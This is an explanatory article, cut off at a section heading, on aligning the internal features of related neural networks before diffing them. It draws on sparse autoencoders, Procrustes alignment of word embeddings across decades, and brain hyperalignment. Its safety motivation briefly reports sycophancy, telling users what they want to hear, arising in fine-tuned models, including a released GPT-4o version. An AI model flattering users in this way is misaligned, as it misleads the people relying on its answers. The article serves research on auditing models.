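# Matching the features of related AI models before comparing them: methods from brain research, crosscoders and similarity scores

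## Why two versions of a model cannot be compared feature by feature

Model diffing is the search for internal differences between two related neural networks, usually an earlier and a later version of the same model. Researchers compare the numbers that the two networks compute while producing their answers, instead of the answers themselves, and try to describe what differs. For example, the new version may represent a concept that the old one doesn't, or use an old concept in a new way. To find such differences, researchers must first know which part of one network corresponds to which part of the other. Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, when they compared the brains of different people.

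Much of the interest in diffing comes from AI safety. Many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular use, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks. One of its examples is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Ordinary safety tests cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens the auditor of a new model to a programmer who has a million lines of code to approve and reviews only the 50 that have changed. Anthropic conjectures that such a comparison might have flagged the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 before the model's release. The analogy overlooks that the programmer, unlike the auditor, is comparing two versions written in the same language.

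### Activations, features and dictionaries

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, and the length of that list is the layer's width. Each layer of a language model produces one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). Pythia-70m, a small open model popular in research, has a width of 512, so each of its activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

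A single number in the list rarely means much by itself. Researchers look instead for features: directions in activation space that stand for one recognisable property of the input, such as being written in French. In the account that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation, since some known representations follow curves or spread over several dimensions.

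An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use this extra room to represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

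Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, causes few errors when each feature is rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and replacing negative values with zero recovers the correct strengths. If all three are present equally, they cancel, and the activation is identical to that of an input with no features. Superposition is well established in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

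If features outnumber the units and nobody knows them in advance, researchers have to estimate them. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a list z that is several times longer than h and almost entirely zeros. Its decoder multiplies z by a matrix D to rebuild h. In the standard version, training minimises

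‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary. The columns of D are the candidate features, which researchers name by looking at the inputs that activate them. These features are estimates and are not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur when researchers retrain it on the same data from another random start. Two dictionaries can therefore differ even when the underlying model has not changed.

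### The same computation in rotated coordinates

Unstable dictionaries are a flaw in the method used to find features, but a deeper obstacle is that the networks themselves can store the same features along different directions. In a two-dimensional example, network A stores feature F along its first axis and feature G along its second. Network B stores the same features in coordinates rotated by about 53 degrees, with F along (0.6, 0.8) and G along (−0.8, 0.6).

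| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 5, G = 0 | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| F = 0, G = 5 | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (−4, −2) |
| F = 5, G = 5 | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | (−6, 2) |

The next layer of A obtains F with the weights (1, 0), and the next layer of B obtains it with the weights (0.6, 0.8). For the first input, B's calculation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the same value as in A, and everything downstream is identical. Yet someone who subtracted the activations would conclude from the first row that F had weakened by 2 and that G, which the input does not contain, had appeared with strength 4, when both differences come only from the rotation of the axes.

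The same can be done with real language models. Most of them are transformers, in which every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. No operation singles out the individual axes of that stream. *SliceGPT* (2024), which presents a method for compressing language models, uses a theorem that one can rotate the activations between layers, build the opposite rotation into the weights that follow, and leave the model's output unchanged. The normalisation step between layers does not prevent this, because it divides an activation by its length, which a rotation does not change. (Models with the older LayerNorm step must first be rewritten into an equivalent form.) *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the same invariance for whole models, so no comparison of outputs can reveal the rotation. This freedom does not extend to the inside of a transformer's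 feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately and so ties the computation to particular axes.

There is evidence that training actually produces models whose internal representations differ largely by a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their random starting point. McCann trained an SAE on one model and applied it to the others. Explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, fell below zero from the third of the six layers onward. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 after McCann applied a single rotation per pair of models, fitted by Procrustes alignment (a method that brings two paired sets of points as close together as possible). These models are very small by current standards, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds for large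 ones.

A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its parent than a model retrained from scratch. Its training starts from the parent's weights, and so in the parent's coordinates, and nothing in that training rewards rotating the whole space. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that SAEs largely transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned version, so subtracting activations is at least a reasonable first attempt. However, the coordinates match less well as training continues. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia-70m run, which span most of that model's training. The dictionary's explained variance was 0.91 on the checkpoint it came from and −0.86 on the other, and a rotation raised the second figure only to 0.73. Fine-tuning is usually far shorter, but *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* still describes features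 that rotate when a language model learns to handle images.

### Three strengths of correspondence

"These two models represent things in the same way" can mean at least three things.

The weakest kind of match between two models is that their activations are similar for the same pairs of inputs. To test for it, one computes a similarity matrix for each model and compares the two. The matrix is a table of how similar the model's activations are for every pair of inputs. The models don't need to share coordinates. In the example above, the activations of the first two inputs are √50 apart in both networks, regardless of how the axes are oriented. CKA, a widely used similarity score, works this way.

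A stronger claim is that a linear map, possibly just a rotation, takes each activation in one model to the corresponding activation in the other. If so, the two models represent the same information in matching subspaces.

The strongest kind of match is between individual features, where a direction in the first model and a direction in the second respond to the same property of the input.

A high similarity score between two models does not establish that their subspaces match, or that their features do. If their similarity matrices, computed from inner products, agreed perfectly, a rotation between the models would have to exist. Actual scores are lower, and a score averaged over all pairs of inputs can be high because both models separate program code from prose, even if they arrange the prose quite differently. Even matching subspaces would not establish matching features, because a rotation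 can line up a whole plane without identifying which directions in it are the features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "car", which seem to be features in a way that "cat + car" and "cat − car" do not, although both pairs span the same plane. In McCann's results, a rotation restored reconstruction to 0.85 or better, but the average correlation between a given dictionary entry's activity in one model and in another was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

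The three tests also do not form a strict hierarchy. A general linear map may stretch some directions and shrink others, so two models can pass the second test with rather different similarity matrices. All three tests concern what the activations contain, not whether the two networks use a feature for the same purpose. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction for claims about a single network, where recovering a feature's direction does not establish how the network uses it.

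### Subjects, voxels and films

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review spanning cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, distinguishes measuring how similar two systems are from bringing them into a shared space. Neuroscientists bring brain scans into a shared space to learn what information different people's responses have in common and to strengthen the signal in group studies. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks of tissue called voxels and records the activity of each over time. Voxels at the same position in two people's brains may respond to different things. But if both people watch the same film, each moment produces a pair of activity patterns, and with enough pairs researchers can fit a map between the two people's patterns.

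For networks, a model takes the place of the subject, its units replace the voxels, and a common set of inputs replaces the film. Brains are easier to match in one respect, because people share a rough anatomy. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared five language models that had from 17 to 49 layers, and found that pairing layers by number made no sense.

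In other respects, models are easier to compare than brains. Brain scans are noisy, and a person's response to a film can change on a second viewing. A network with fixed weights gives the same activations each time it runs on the same input, apart from rounding, and researchers can test as many inputs as their computing resources allow. Noise can therefore make two brains match poorly, but a poor match between two models must come from a real difference, the wrong kind of map or too few inputs. Researchers can also add or remove a feature's direction during a model's computation and observe how the output changes. This tests whether matched features affect the output in the same way, and human neuroscience has no method nearly as precise.

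### False matches, false differences and two checks

A spurious correspondence is a reported match between two items that do not carry the same information or have the same function. Anthropic illustrates it with a bilingual dictionary that has no place for untranslatable words. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", and an editor checking for new entries would miss it. A spurious difference is the opposite error, in which the method reports something as new or missing although both models have it. Network B in the table above would produce one on every row. Barez and colleagues warn that even crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once, can report features as new when they have only rotated during fine-tuning. For a safety auditor, the false match is more dangerous because it hides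 a change. False differences take time to check, and enough of them will make the real ones hard to find.

Two checks catch many such errors. The first is to score a map only on inputs held out from fitting. Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps between their models from 128 short texts at a time. A map between two models of width 2,048 has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers. With far fewer texts than dimensions, such a map can generally send the 128 activations exactly onto any targets, even the activations of the wrong texts, so a perfect score on those texts would be meaningless. They therefore held out 32 other texts, mapped each one across, and checked whether its nearest neighbour in the second model was the same text. Guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time. Every fitted step must use only the training texts. In a related analysis, they had at first fitted a compression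 step to all the texts, which raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

The second check, the shuffled-pairing test, scrambles which input in one model goes with which input in the other, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to show what the method gives when there is no real match. Gabriel and colleagues first tested whether their models agreed on which of eight categories of text, such as questions or logical reasoning, resemble each other. The agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But when they shuffled the category labels, the average was still 0.63, and about one shuffle in twenty did as well as the true labels, because large groups of texts resemble each other in shallow ways, such as word length, however they are sorted. For individual texts, the agreement at the final layer was lower, at 0.64, but it was much better evidence of a real match because the shuffled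 scores centred on zero, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04.

Shuffling guards against agreement that would arise without any true pairing, but not against agreement that is real but trivial. At the embedding layer, where a model has only looked up a vector for each token, the same five models agreed at 0.90 or above because they had all received the same words.

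## Word vectors from successive decades: Procrustes alignment

Computational linguists encountered the rotation problem when they used trained models, far simpler than language models, to study how words change meaning. A word-embedding method such as word2vec is trained on a large body of text and gives each word a single vector, often of 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. Linguists usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, and 1 minus that cosine is the cosine distance. To see which words changed during the twentieth century, they can train one set of vectors on books from the 1900s and another on books from the 1990s, then compare each word's two vectors.

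Comparing the raw vectors fails for the same reason as comparing networks A and B above. Training optimizes the dot products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those dot products unchanged, so the rotation each training run finds is a matter of chance.

### The best rotation between two sets of points

Let X be a matrix with one column per word, holding the old vectors, and let Y hold the new vectors of the same words in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises

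‖QX − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

Procrustes alignment finds the matrix Q that minimises the sum, over all words, of the squared distance between the mapped old vector and the new one. Q must satisfy QᵀQ = I, so it can only rotate or reflect the vectors. This preserves every length and dot product, since (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v. Each word therefore keeps the neighbours it had in its own decade.

Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966. Expanding the square gives

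‖QX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀYXᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that makes this trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the matrix YXᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative. Substituting this and reordering the product inside the trace gives

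tr(QᵀYXᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + …, with Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is also orthogonal and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which happens when Q = UVᵀ. The calculation takes little computation because, for 300-dimensional vectors, YXᵀ is a 300 × 300 matrix however many words there are.

### Two laws of changing meaning

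In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) applied Procrustes alignment to six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese, the largest with about 850 billion words of English from Google Books. They trained separate vectors for each decade, rotated each decade's vectors to align with the next decade's, and used the remaining cosine distance between a word's two vectors as a measure of how much its meaning had changed.

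They first checked the vectors against 28 documented shifts, such as the movement of *gay* away from "happy" and towards "homosexual". With the largest collection, word2vec got the direction right every time. However, this test tracks the similarity between pairs of words within each decade, so it doesn't test the alignment. A second test used the aligned distances. They took the ten words in English fiction whose word2vec vectors had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged seven of the changes to be real. One was *wanting*, which had gone from "lacking" to "wishing". A false one, *romance*, was listed because some scanned books had advertisements on their covers.

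Hamilton and colleagues then studied all words that occurred more than 500 times in both of two successive decades, and proposed two laws. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly, with the rate of change proportional to a negative power of frequency (the exponent ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 across the collections). Under the law of innovation, words with many meanings change faster than equally frequent words with few, with exponents from 0.08 to 0.53. They estimated how many meanings a word has by measuring how rarely the words that appear near it occur with one another.

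These laws depend on small distances for thousands of ordinary words, and a list of ten extreme cases is a weak test of those distances. The researchers did foresee that a rare word's vector, which depends on few occurrences, will differ between two samples of text even if the word means the same in both. They argued that word2vec avoided this problem because they had started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors, and noted that this starting point might even bias the result in the opposite direction.

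### The same laws where nothing had changed

Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, proposed a stricter standard, that a law about how word meanings change should vanish, or at least weaken, in text where no meaning can have changed. They drew 10 million five-word snippets of English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. For the control, they shuffled the snippets so that every "decade" contained an even mixture of all ten. This control scrambles the dates of the text, while the shuffled-pairing test described above scrambles which inputs belong together.

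The law of conformity was almost as strong in the shuffled text. *Semantic change at large* (Dubossarsky, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the genuine text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. In a regression that also allowed for differences between individual words, frequency explained 67 percent of the variance in the genuine text and 56 percent in the shuffled text. Adding the number of meanings raised these figures only to 68 and 60 percent. Dubossarsky and others had proposed another law in 2015, that typical members of a category change less than marginal ones, and this effect also shrank greatly.

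The study includes a short proof that some apparent change is unavoidable. Let x and y be two independent estimates of the vector of an unchanged word, both scaled to length 1. The expected value of ‖x − y‖² is twice the total variance of an estimate. For vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² also equals 2 − 2x·y, which is twice the cosine distance. The expected cosine distance therefore equals the variance, which is zero only if the estimates contain no noise. Rare words have noisier estimates, so they seem to change more.

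Compression caused more of this problem than rotation did, because it distorted rare words more than frequent ones. In samples taken entirely from 1999, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.295 for PPMI vectors, which list how much more often than chance a word occurs with each of many context words. After the researchers compressed each vector to 300 numbers, the correlation was −0.793.

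The shuffled control has weaknesses too. The 2017 study's main analysis used compressed PPMI vectors, while Hamilton and colleagues had based their laws on word2vec. The study reports similar results for word2vec, but only in passing. *A Wind of Change* (2019) says that shuffling may also not produce a completely neutral text. If a word had one meaning in early texts and another in late ones, shuffling gives every period a mixture of both, and a method sensitive to this mixture may measure more change than it did before shuffling. Some of the change measured in the control would then come from the shuffling itself.

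Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, partly defended the law of conformity. Rettenmeier used twenty decades of American English and, as a control, the same texts divided at random into twenty batches. Rettenmeier ran three embedding methods 32 times on each decade or batch, with the documents in a different order each time, then aligned the 32 results by Procrustes and averaged them before measuring change.

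| Method | Runs averaged | Variance explained by frequency, genuine decades | Variance explained by frequency, random batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1 | 30% | 7% |
| word2vec | 32 | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 1 | 61% | 45% |
| GloVe | 32 | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| fastText | 32 | 35% | 8% |

With word2vec, the effect of frequency was much larger in the genuine decades than in the control of random batches even before averaging, and after averaging it disappeared from the control. Frequent words therefore probably do change more slowly, at least in American English. With GloVe, however, two fifths of the effect remained in the control. Averaging removes the randomness of training but not the noise from having few examples of a rare word, since those examples are the same in all 32 runs. Rettenmeier did not retest the law of innovation, and the method requires 32 times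 as much computation for training.

### How much noise the alignment adds

None of these controls isolates the error introduced by the rotation itself. In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) tried to measure that error by comparing alignment with temporal referencing, a method that needs no alignment. Temporal referencing tags each word under study with its decade, then trains one model on all decades at once. *Computer* in a 1920s text and *computer* in a 1960s text then count as different words, each with its own vector. The context words stay untagged, so all the vectors share one set of coordinates.

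The researchers ran both methods on American English from 1920 to 1970 and on a shuffled version of the same text. They subtracted the average cosine distance in the shuffled text from that in the original and treated the difference as real change. For word2vec, this difference was 0.033 with alignment and 0.059 with temporal referencing, a gain of 0.026. Part of that gain could come from pooling the context words of all decades, which gives the model more data. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with PPMI vectors, which need no rotation because each coordinate belongs to a fixed context word. The gain was only 0.005, and they concluded that alignment adds considerable noise. This is plausible, but it assumes that pooling helps both kinds of vector about equally.

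In a second experiment, they simulated changes in meaning. They randomly divided contemporary text into seven artificial periods and, for 356 words, gradually added sentences in which the word replaced a different one, using pairs such as *shoulders* and *horde*. In another 356 control cases, the word's frequency rose by the same amount but the word gained no new meaning. They counted a word as changed if its largest jump fell on one of the four steps where they had changed the mix of sentences, and as stable if it fell on the first or last step.

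Aligned word2vec recognised 86 percent of the changes involving unrelated words and 78 percent of those involving related ones, about as many as temporal referencing (91 and 78 percent). But it classified only 37 percent of the stable words correctly, compared with 57 percent for temporal referencing and 33 percent for picking a step at random. Here the noise from alignment mostly produced false differences. The test somewhat favours temporal referencing, because the stable words became more frequent and their vectors less noisy. This tends to put the largest jump at the first step, where it counts as correct.

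Temporal referencing requires retraining the model on the original texts. It also assumes that the context words keep roughly the same meaning across the decades.

### Aligning changed words to themselves

Procrustes alignment would have a problem even with noise-free vectors. Suppose a language has three words, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In the new version only the third word moves, turning 90 degrees to (−1, 1).

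The matrix YXᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 2). For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace to maximise is 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ, which is largest, about 2.83, at 45 degrees. No reflection gives more than 2. The best map therefore rotates all the old vectors by 45 degrees, even though two of the three words had not moved.

| Word | Old vector | New vector | Real turn | Old vector after alignment | Apparent turn |
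|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0° | (−0.71, 0.71) | 45° |
| Third | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 90° | (0, 1.41) | 45° |

After alignment, all three words seem to have changed equally. Without any rotation, the total squared error would have been 4, all of it from the third word. The 45-degree rotation lowers the total to 2.34 by spreading the error over all three words. Because squaring penalises large errors most heavily, the method selects this rotation even though only the third word actually changed.

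Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2020), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, call this a "self-contradicting objective". Procrustes alignment is used to find words that have moved, but it first brings all words, including those, as close as possible to their former positions.

How much this matters depends on how many words changed and in which directions. With 100 stable words in the example, half on each axis, the best rotation would be only about 1 degree. Changes in unrelated directions also tend to cancel out in YXᵀ. A large group of words that all turn the same way is a serious problem, because the map absorbs their shared turn. The same would happen if fine-tuning moved many of a model's features together. The auditor would see too little change in those features and some false change in the rest.

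#### Choosing anchor words

One remedy is to fit the rotation only on anchors, words believed to be stable, and then apply it to the whole vocabulary. In the example, anchoring on the first and second words gives the correct answer, which is no rotation. But this requires knowing beforehand which words are stable, and the vectors alone are not always enough to determine that. Anchoring on the second and third words instead would give a mirror reflection that also fits its anchors exactly, and the first word would appear to have reversed direction. Preferring the first pair requires outside knowledge or, when there are many more than three words, the assumption that most of them are stable.

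Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019), in *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, use an algorithm to choose the anchors. It first does an ordinary Procrustes fit on all words. For each word, it then estimates whether the new vector is more likely to be the rotated old one plus a small error or a draw from a broad distribution of unrelated points. It refits the rotation without the words in the second group and repeats both steps until the proportion of anchors stabilizes.

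On English vectors from the 1900s and 1990s, the new procedure excluded all ten of the most-changed words found by Hamilton and colleagues. It also repaired some matches between stable words. After ordinary alignment, the 1900s word nearest to the modern *driver* was *stepped*, and after the new procedure it was *driver*. But the algorithm excluded 45.5 percent of the vocabulary, and it is unlikely that nearly half of all English words changed their meaning in 90 years. Only 121 of the excluded words remained after the researchers removed infrequent ones. Exclusion therefore means that a word fits the rotation badly, often because its vector is poorly estimated. Since the first fit includes the changed words, a large enough group of them could also cause the algorithm to keep the wrong words.

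#### Comparing neighbours instead

Gonen and colleagues avoid the map by listing each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in each set of vectors and counting how many words appear on both lists. The fewer words the lists share, the more the word's use has probably changed. Rotating the vectors does not change a word's neighbours, so this is a form of the weakest kind of correspondence described above.

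The lists also help explain the result. In tweets by celebrities, *harlem* had different neighbours for performers, who meant the part of New York, than for athletes, who meant a basketball team. When Gonen and colleagues retrained the vectors from another random start, their method returned more of the same words than alignment did in every collection they tried.

Its accuracy was less consistent. On a German test set of 21 words whose use differs between general and specialised texts, its ranking correlated with human judgements at 0.859, against 0.800 for alignment. On 19 German words that had changed over time, it reached only 0.59, against 0.814. With so few words, neither result is firm. The method also needs a large vocabulary and good vectors, and it can miss a change that a word shares with its neighbours, because words that move as a group may keep nearly the same neighbour lists.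 Gonen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because personal names tend to move in such groups and fill the top of the rankings that alignment methods produce. An auditor comparing two AI models, however, might want to find features that moved together.

### When a rotation is enough

Two sets of vectors with identical dot products, as explained above, differ only by a rotation or reflection. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved how much of this survives when the dot products agree only approximately. For vectors with D numbers each,

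if ‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖ ≤ ε, then the smallest possible ‖QX − Y‖ is at most (2D)^¼ √ε

The entries of XᵀX and YᵀY are the dot products between all pairs of items in each set. If the root mean squared difference between the two sets of dot products is δ, the mean squared distance after the best rotation is at most δ√(2D). A constructed example reaches this limit, so no general guarantee of this form can be stronger.

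The guarantee is rather loose for detecting changes. With 300-dimensional vectors of length 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a mean squared distance of 0.245, or an average cosine distance of about 0.12. That is at least twice the real change that *Time-Out* measured over a decade. Maystre and colleagues found that actual text-embedding models came much closer than the limit requires. But the theorem limits only the average over all items, so a few items could still have changed a great deal.

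Maystre and colleagues mainly wanted to keep models compatible, so they treated leftover differences as a nuisance rather than something to study. One application was upgrading a search engine that stores a vector for every document and compares it with the vector of the user's query. If the operator replaces the query model but cannot recompute the document vectors, the query and document vectors no longer share coordinates. The researchers tried all 49 combinations of seven embedding models on three search tasks. Without alignment, searches that combined two different models failed almost completely. A rotation fitted on 10,000 documents made them usable, and on two of the three tasks a stronger query model could substantially improve the results even with the old document vectors. Fitting the rotation on more documents helped little.

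Maystre and colleagues also tried an unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and shrink directions as well as rotate them. Such a map always fits the paired vectors at least as closely as a rotation does, but searches with an upgraded query model usually worked better with the rotation, probably because it preserved the stronger model's geometry. A rotation is also preferable for detecting changes, because an unrestricted map can remove every difference that a rotation can and many others. A smaller distance after alignment may therefore only mean that the map has removed more of the difference.

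## People watching the same film: hyperalignment and the shared response model

Linguists who compare word vectors from two decades can pair them by word, because the same word occurs in both. Neuroscientists have traditionally paired the voxels of different brains by position. They stretch each person's scan to fit a standard atlas, so that the same coordinates mark about the same anatomical place in everyone.

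This works for coarse patterns. In the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise what they see, the areas that respond most to faces and to houses lie in roughly the same places in different people. Telling a monkey's face from a dog's depends on finer patterns, which vary from voxel to voxel. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, noted that nobody had reported a consistent arrangement of these finer patterns across brains.

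Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, looked for such a mismatch in 16 people who had watched an episode of the television series *Sherlock* during functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They split the people at random into two groups, averaged the scans within each group, and correlated the two averages across 813 voxels at each moment. The mean correlation was only 0.26, and it rose when they blurred the scans by averaging neighbouring voxels. Blurring removes noise, which could explain the rise. But one would also expect a rise if people share a response whose fine details sit in slightly different places, because blurring erases those details.

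### Rotating everyone into a common space

Haxby's team treated the activity of all the voxels at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, rather than trying to match individual voxels. As a person watches a film, their brain activity traces a path through this space. If two people process the film in similar ways, their paths should have similar shapes, even if the axes differ. A Procrustes rotation can then align one path with the other, pairing moments of the film instead of words.

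A group of people needs a common target. Hyperalignment, the method that Haxby and colleagues introduced, builds one in three passes:

1. Choose any person as the reference. Rotate a second person's path onto the first and average the two, moment by moment. Rotate a third person's path onto that average, update the average, and continue through the group.
2. Rotate everyone's path onto the average from the first pass, then compute a new average of all the rotated paths.
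3. Rotate everyone onto the new average and store each person's rotation matrix.

The stored matrix can convert any later recording from the same voxels into the common space. Each axis of that space is a weighted sum of voxels, with different weights for each person.

Hyperalignment is a sequential version of generalized Procrustes analysis, which John Gower published in 1975. If Xᵢ holds person i's recording, with one row per voxel and one column per moment, Gower's problem is to minimise

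‖Q₁X₁ − M‖² + ‖Q₂X₂ − M‖² + …

where every Qᵢ is a rotation or reflection and M is the average of the rotated recordings. No formula gives all the rotations at once, because M depends on them, so the usual solution alternates between updating the rotations and updating M.

Because hyperalignment adds people one at a time, its result depends on their order. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, reordered a group of 31 film viewers 100 times and measured how accurately the aligned data identified scenes. Across these orders, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the brain region. The order therefore matters little for matching people, although it changes the axes of the common space.

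### Recognising a scene from other people's brains

In the original experiment, 21 people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner that recorded their brain activity every three seconds. Haxby and colleagues used 1,000 voxels of the ventral temporal cortex and aligned the two hemispheres separately.

For the main test, they chose the voxels and fitted the rotations using data from one half of the film, then applied the rotations to the other half. They took an 18-second segment of one person's recording and correlated it with the other people's average response to the same segment and to more than 1,000 other segments. An identification counted as correct only if the right segment had the highest correlation.

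The researchers also tested whether rotations fitted on the whole film worked for still pictures. Ten of the participants had seen pictures of seven kinds of faces and objects, and the other eleven had seen pictures of six animal species. The researchers trained a classifier on other people's responses and used it to identify what each person was looking at.

| Test | Chance | Matched by anatomy | Hyperaligned | Classifier trained on the same person |
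|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Faces and objects | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

The film result is good evidence that the people's responses matched apart from a rotation. A rotation preserves distances, so it cannot make the shapes of two response paths more similar. It could align the responses to the unseen half of the film only because their paths already had similar shapes.

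The last column does not show that people's representations are identical. For faces and objects, the classifier trained on other people had 441 examples from nine brains, while the one trained on the same person had 49. The extra examples could have made up for information lost in the alignment.

The alignment did not depend on the film showing the same kinds of animals as the still pictures. When the researchers removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after it, the accuracy on the still pictures barely changed.

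The variety of the film did matter. Rotations fitted on the still pictures worked well for those pictures but poorly for the film. Among the ten people who had seen faces and objects, accuracy on film segments fell from 65.8 to 17.6 percent, and among the eleven who had seen animals it fell from 74.9 to 28.3 percent. This happens because a direction in which the recordings hardly vary contributes almost nothing to the error that the Procrustes solution minimises, so noise largely determines where the rotation sends it. For the same reason, a rotation between two language models could be unreliable for program code if it was fitted only on English prose.

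### A smaller common response

Hyperalignment gives the common space as many dimensions as there are voxels, but people may share far fewer. After alignment, Haxby and colleagues kept only the 35 directions along which the average response to the film varied most, and still identified 68.3 percent of the film segments.

The shared response model (SRM) of Chen and colleagues includes this reduction in the fit itself. It describes each person's recording as

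Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ

S is the shared response, with k rows and one column per moment. Wᵢ is person i's basis, which has one row per voxel and k columns and converts the shared response into that person's voxels. Eᵢ contains whatever the model leaves unexplained. In its basic form, the method minimises

‖X₁ − W₁S‖² + ‖X₂ − W₂S‖² + …, subject to WᵢᵀWᵢ = I

The constraint makes the columns of each Wᵢ orthonormal, so they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Chen and colleagues see no reason to believe that important brain patterns are at right angles. They use the constraint because it makes the calculation robust and preserves the geometry of the response over time.

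The fit alternates between two steps until the total error stops falling. With the bases fixed, the best S is the average of WᵢᵀXᵢ over all people. With S fixed, finding each person's basis is a separate Procrustes problem, whose solution is Wᵢ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵢSᵀ. Neither step can increase the total error, but the result is not guaranteed to be the best possible solution.

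An alternative to the SRM's objective is to compare people within the small space, by minimising the sum of ‖WᵢᵀXᵢ − S‖². The two objectives are equivalent when k equals the number of voxels, which is the case hyperalignment addresses, but the alternative can fail badly for smaller k. Suppose each person has one voxel that follows the film, with some noise, and one dead voxel that always reads zero. If k is 1, choosing the dead voxel in everyone gives a perfect score, because all the projected responses are zero and therefore equal. The SRM's objective penalises this choice because it leaves all the real activity unexplained. When Chen and colleagues tried the alternative on film data, its accuracy on new data fell as its training error decreased.

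The full SRM is probabilistic and also estimates how noisy each person's recording is, so that noisier recordings influence S less. The experimenter chooses k, usually by checking performance on held-out data. For the *Sherlock* recordings, the researchers fitted separate models to two groups' responses to half of the episode, rotated one model's shared response onto the other's, and correlated the groups' responses to the other half. The correlation with k = 813, which involves no reduction, was about the same as after the strongest blurring, and it was 33 percent higher with k = 50.

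They also repeated the film-segment test on three sets of recordings. This time they estimated S without the test person, then fitted that person's basis to the finished S. The SRM identified segments more accurately than hyperalignment did in all three sets.

#### Subtracting what everyone shares

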